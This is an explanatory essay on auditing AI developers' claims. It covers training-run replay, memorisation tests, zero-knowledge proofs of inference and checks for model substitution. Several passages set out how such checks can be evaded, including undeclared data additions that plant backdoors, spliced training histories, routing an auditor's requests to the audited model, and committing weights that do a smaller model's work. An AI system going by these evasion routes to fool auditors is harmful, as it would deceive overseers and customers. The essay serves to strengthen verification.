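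The seed prevents a developer from inventing a training history for weights it already has. Without it, the developer could pick starting weights close to the finished ones, or rearrange harmless data so that training pushed the weights toward them. Because the seed depends on the data, changing one character of the data changes both the starting weights and the whole order. The developer therefore can't plan a training run that ends at the finished weights.

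The cheap tests rely on a habit of language models. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues define the model's memorisation of a passage as

average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. If memorisation of the data that the developer declares for the seventh segment doesn't jump at the seventh checkpoint, the developer probably didn't use that data there. Running these tests on 1% of the data costs about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, before any repeated segments.

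In Choi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, the tests exposed invented checkpoints and a training history spliced together from two runs. Extra data is harder to catch, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. When the researchers added 5% of undeclared computer code to a single segment, the memorisation test missed it. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating the training gave a clearly different result.

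### How many segments should a verifier repeat?

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier has to sample. Suppose that 1% of the segments are false and that repeating a false one always exposes it. The chance that 100 random segments include at least one false one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

and for 300 segments it is 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%. In a run of 10,000 segments, 300 would be only 3% of the work.

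A developer who cheated carefully would falsify fewer segments. If only one segment in a thousand is false, repeating 300 segments has a 26% chance of finding a false one, and the verifier needs to repeat about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. The developer also has to save checkpoints often enough to divide the run into that many segments. The GPT-2 run had 18. For a model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, ten thousand checkpoints would take up 640 terabytes.

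Repeating a false segment doesn't always expose it, either. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't detect small additions of data, such as a few copyrighted works or the examples needed to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a rare input triggers). It probably also misses leaked test questions, since even a hundred copies of a test would be a tiny part of a large model's training text. The method is better at catching a developer that hides a whole category of data or a large part of its training than one that hides leaked test questions.

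It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training material as it goes, so the developer can't commit to it in advance. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning can cause odd habits like the goblins. And the verifier has to see everything the developer wants to hide and needs hardware similar to the developer's.

Later work tries to do without a verifier that has a full copy. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that commits to a model's intermediate results during fine-tuning, then has trusted hardware repeat random pieces of the computation. The system made training 11% to 36% slower. For a model with 14 billion weights, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so 200,000 examples would take roughly 17 to 30 terabytes.

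### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is usually that the weights matching a published cryptographic commitment produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. Anyone can check the proof, even years later, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

The person checking doesn't repeat the calculation. Suppose that one step should produce the numbers 3, 5 and 2, but the developer claims 3, 5 and 4. Each list can become a formula:

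3 + 5z + 2z² and 3 + 5z + 4z².

After the developer has committed to its list, the checker picks z at random. The formulas differ by 2z², so they agree only if z is 0. In general, formulas for two different lists of n numbers agree for at most n − 1 values of z. If the checker chooses among 2 billion values, a false list of 1,000 numbers has at most about a one in 2 million chance of passing. Real systems choose from far more values.

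A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and similar random checks can confirm that a claimed result is right. To keep the weights secret, the developer mixes random numbers into the values it reveals, in a way that still lets the checks work.

Producing such proofs takes a lot of computation, but much less than it used to. The table uses figures that Xia and colleagues collected and others from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the comparison is rough.

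| System | Model | Proving time per token | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | 0.39 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 0.023 seconds | No |
| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, about 16 billion of them used for each token | 0.009 seconds | Yes |

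Wang has also converted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, into a form suitable for such proofs.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so an auditor could have a thousand such requests proved for $64. A company that answers billions of requests could hardly prove them all. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable is therefore mainly useful for open-weight models, where a customer may want to check that a hosting company is running the model it claims to run.

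FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, hides the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that producing a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the same text. By default, each proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser standard.

Sable and FlashProve both convert the model to whole numbers before proving its answers, because proofs need exact arithmetic. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests the server is handling. On a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time. The developer therefore has to give its customers the whole-number version, because the proof doesn't cover the original. An auditor would have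 to run safety tests on that version too, since its answers differ.

Song's own system leaves the original model unchanged and proves only random parts of the calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Catching a company that skips a tenth takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

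*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs even less computation. The developer commits to all the activations behind an answer and reveals only the few that the checker asks for. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the method assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different activations, which isn't mathematically guaranteed.

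### Proofs about training

Proving a training run this way is much harder, because a run repeats a large calculation many thousands of times. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues would take six months to prove, even if each step of the larger model took no longer. Proving fine-tuning is closer to practical. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning in two to four minutes, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is still about a thousand times as long as the step takes to run.

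Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a test result instead of the training. The auditor first announces the criterion, such as how well the model predicts medical text or how its errors differ between two groups. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test items, so it can't retrain the model to fit them. The developer then proves the score without showing the weights.

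Proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. Liang and colleagues timed these operations separately on artificial inputs, so a complete proof would take longer. The developer also sees the test items, so they can't be reused to test its next model. An auditor whose items are expensive to write would be better off using an enclave.

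### Is the audited model the one in use?

A developer could get excellent results from any of these methods and then give its customers a different model, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. This is called model substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a fine-tuned variant or another company's model. A company may do this to save money, perhaps only at busy times, without intending to deceive an auditor.

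Customers and outside auditors usually have only the model's answers to go on. *CertClaim* (2026) describes three kinds of test they can use:

- Comparing the distribution of many answers from the service with the distribution from the claimed model.
- Fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its answers to a few special questions or by mistakes that it makes consistently.
- Giving an AI agent several tools that do the same job and recording which ones it picks.

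All three compare the service with the claimed model in one particular set-up. An honest company that changes its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) or the randomness of its answers can therefore appear to be cheating. A model derived from the claimed one may also pass as the original. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on outputs are often not very robust against realistic substitution.

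Partial substitution is especially hard to spot. If a company sends 5% of its requests to a cheaper model, an auditor who makes 100 requests will almost certainly get some of that model's answers, but has to recognise about five slightly worse answers among 95 good ones. And a company that knows which account belongs to the auditor can send all of the auditor's requests to the right model.

Auditors can do better if they have the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used to choose each word, because they can then repeat a request and compare the answers. Song points out that customers of closed models have none of these, but evaluators working inside the company could have all three. The company could also run its public service in enclaves, with an attestation that includes a hash of the audited weights. Customers could then check that hash themselves, though they would still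 have to trust the chip makers, as in the Gemini pilot.

Proofs could cover the rest at a reasonable cost if the company doesn't have to prove every reply. Xia and colleagues suggest that the company record a commitment for each reply as it is sent, and that an auditor later choose some at random for proof. If 1% of the replies came from another model, 300 proofs would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, as with the training segments. Those proofs would cost about $19 at Sable's price for a 32-billion-weight model. Proofs for a larger closed model would cost more, and customers would need a way to confirm that the company had recorded their replies.

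The committed weights have to be the ones the auditor tested. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make a large model do only the work of a much smaller one. A customer who paid for a large model is cheated, but every proof remains valid because the provider did use the committed weights. An auditor who tested those weights is not misled, because the test results are accurate for the model the provider runs.

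### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that a developer ran a test correctly, but not that the test is good. An enclave could have run any of the five safety scorers that disagreed widely about the same answers, and signed a record of the software it ran. Liang and colleagues caution that their certificates are evidence about one stated property, not a broader guarantee of safety.

The risk may also lie outside the model, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. For example, a proof about a model's answers can't show whether employees ignored a warning.

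A commitment to training data also doesn't show whether the data is harmless. The hash of instructions for growing dangerous viruses looks just like the hash of a cookery book. Someone still has to search the data, which an auditor could do inside an enclave, and judge what the model might learn from it.
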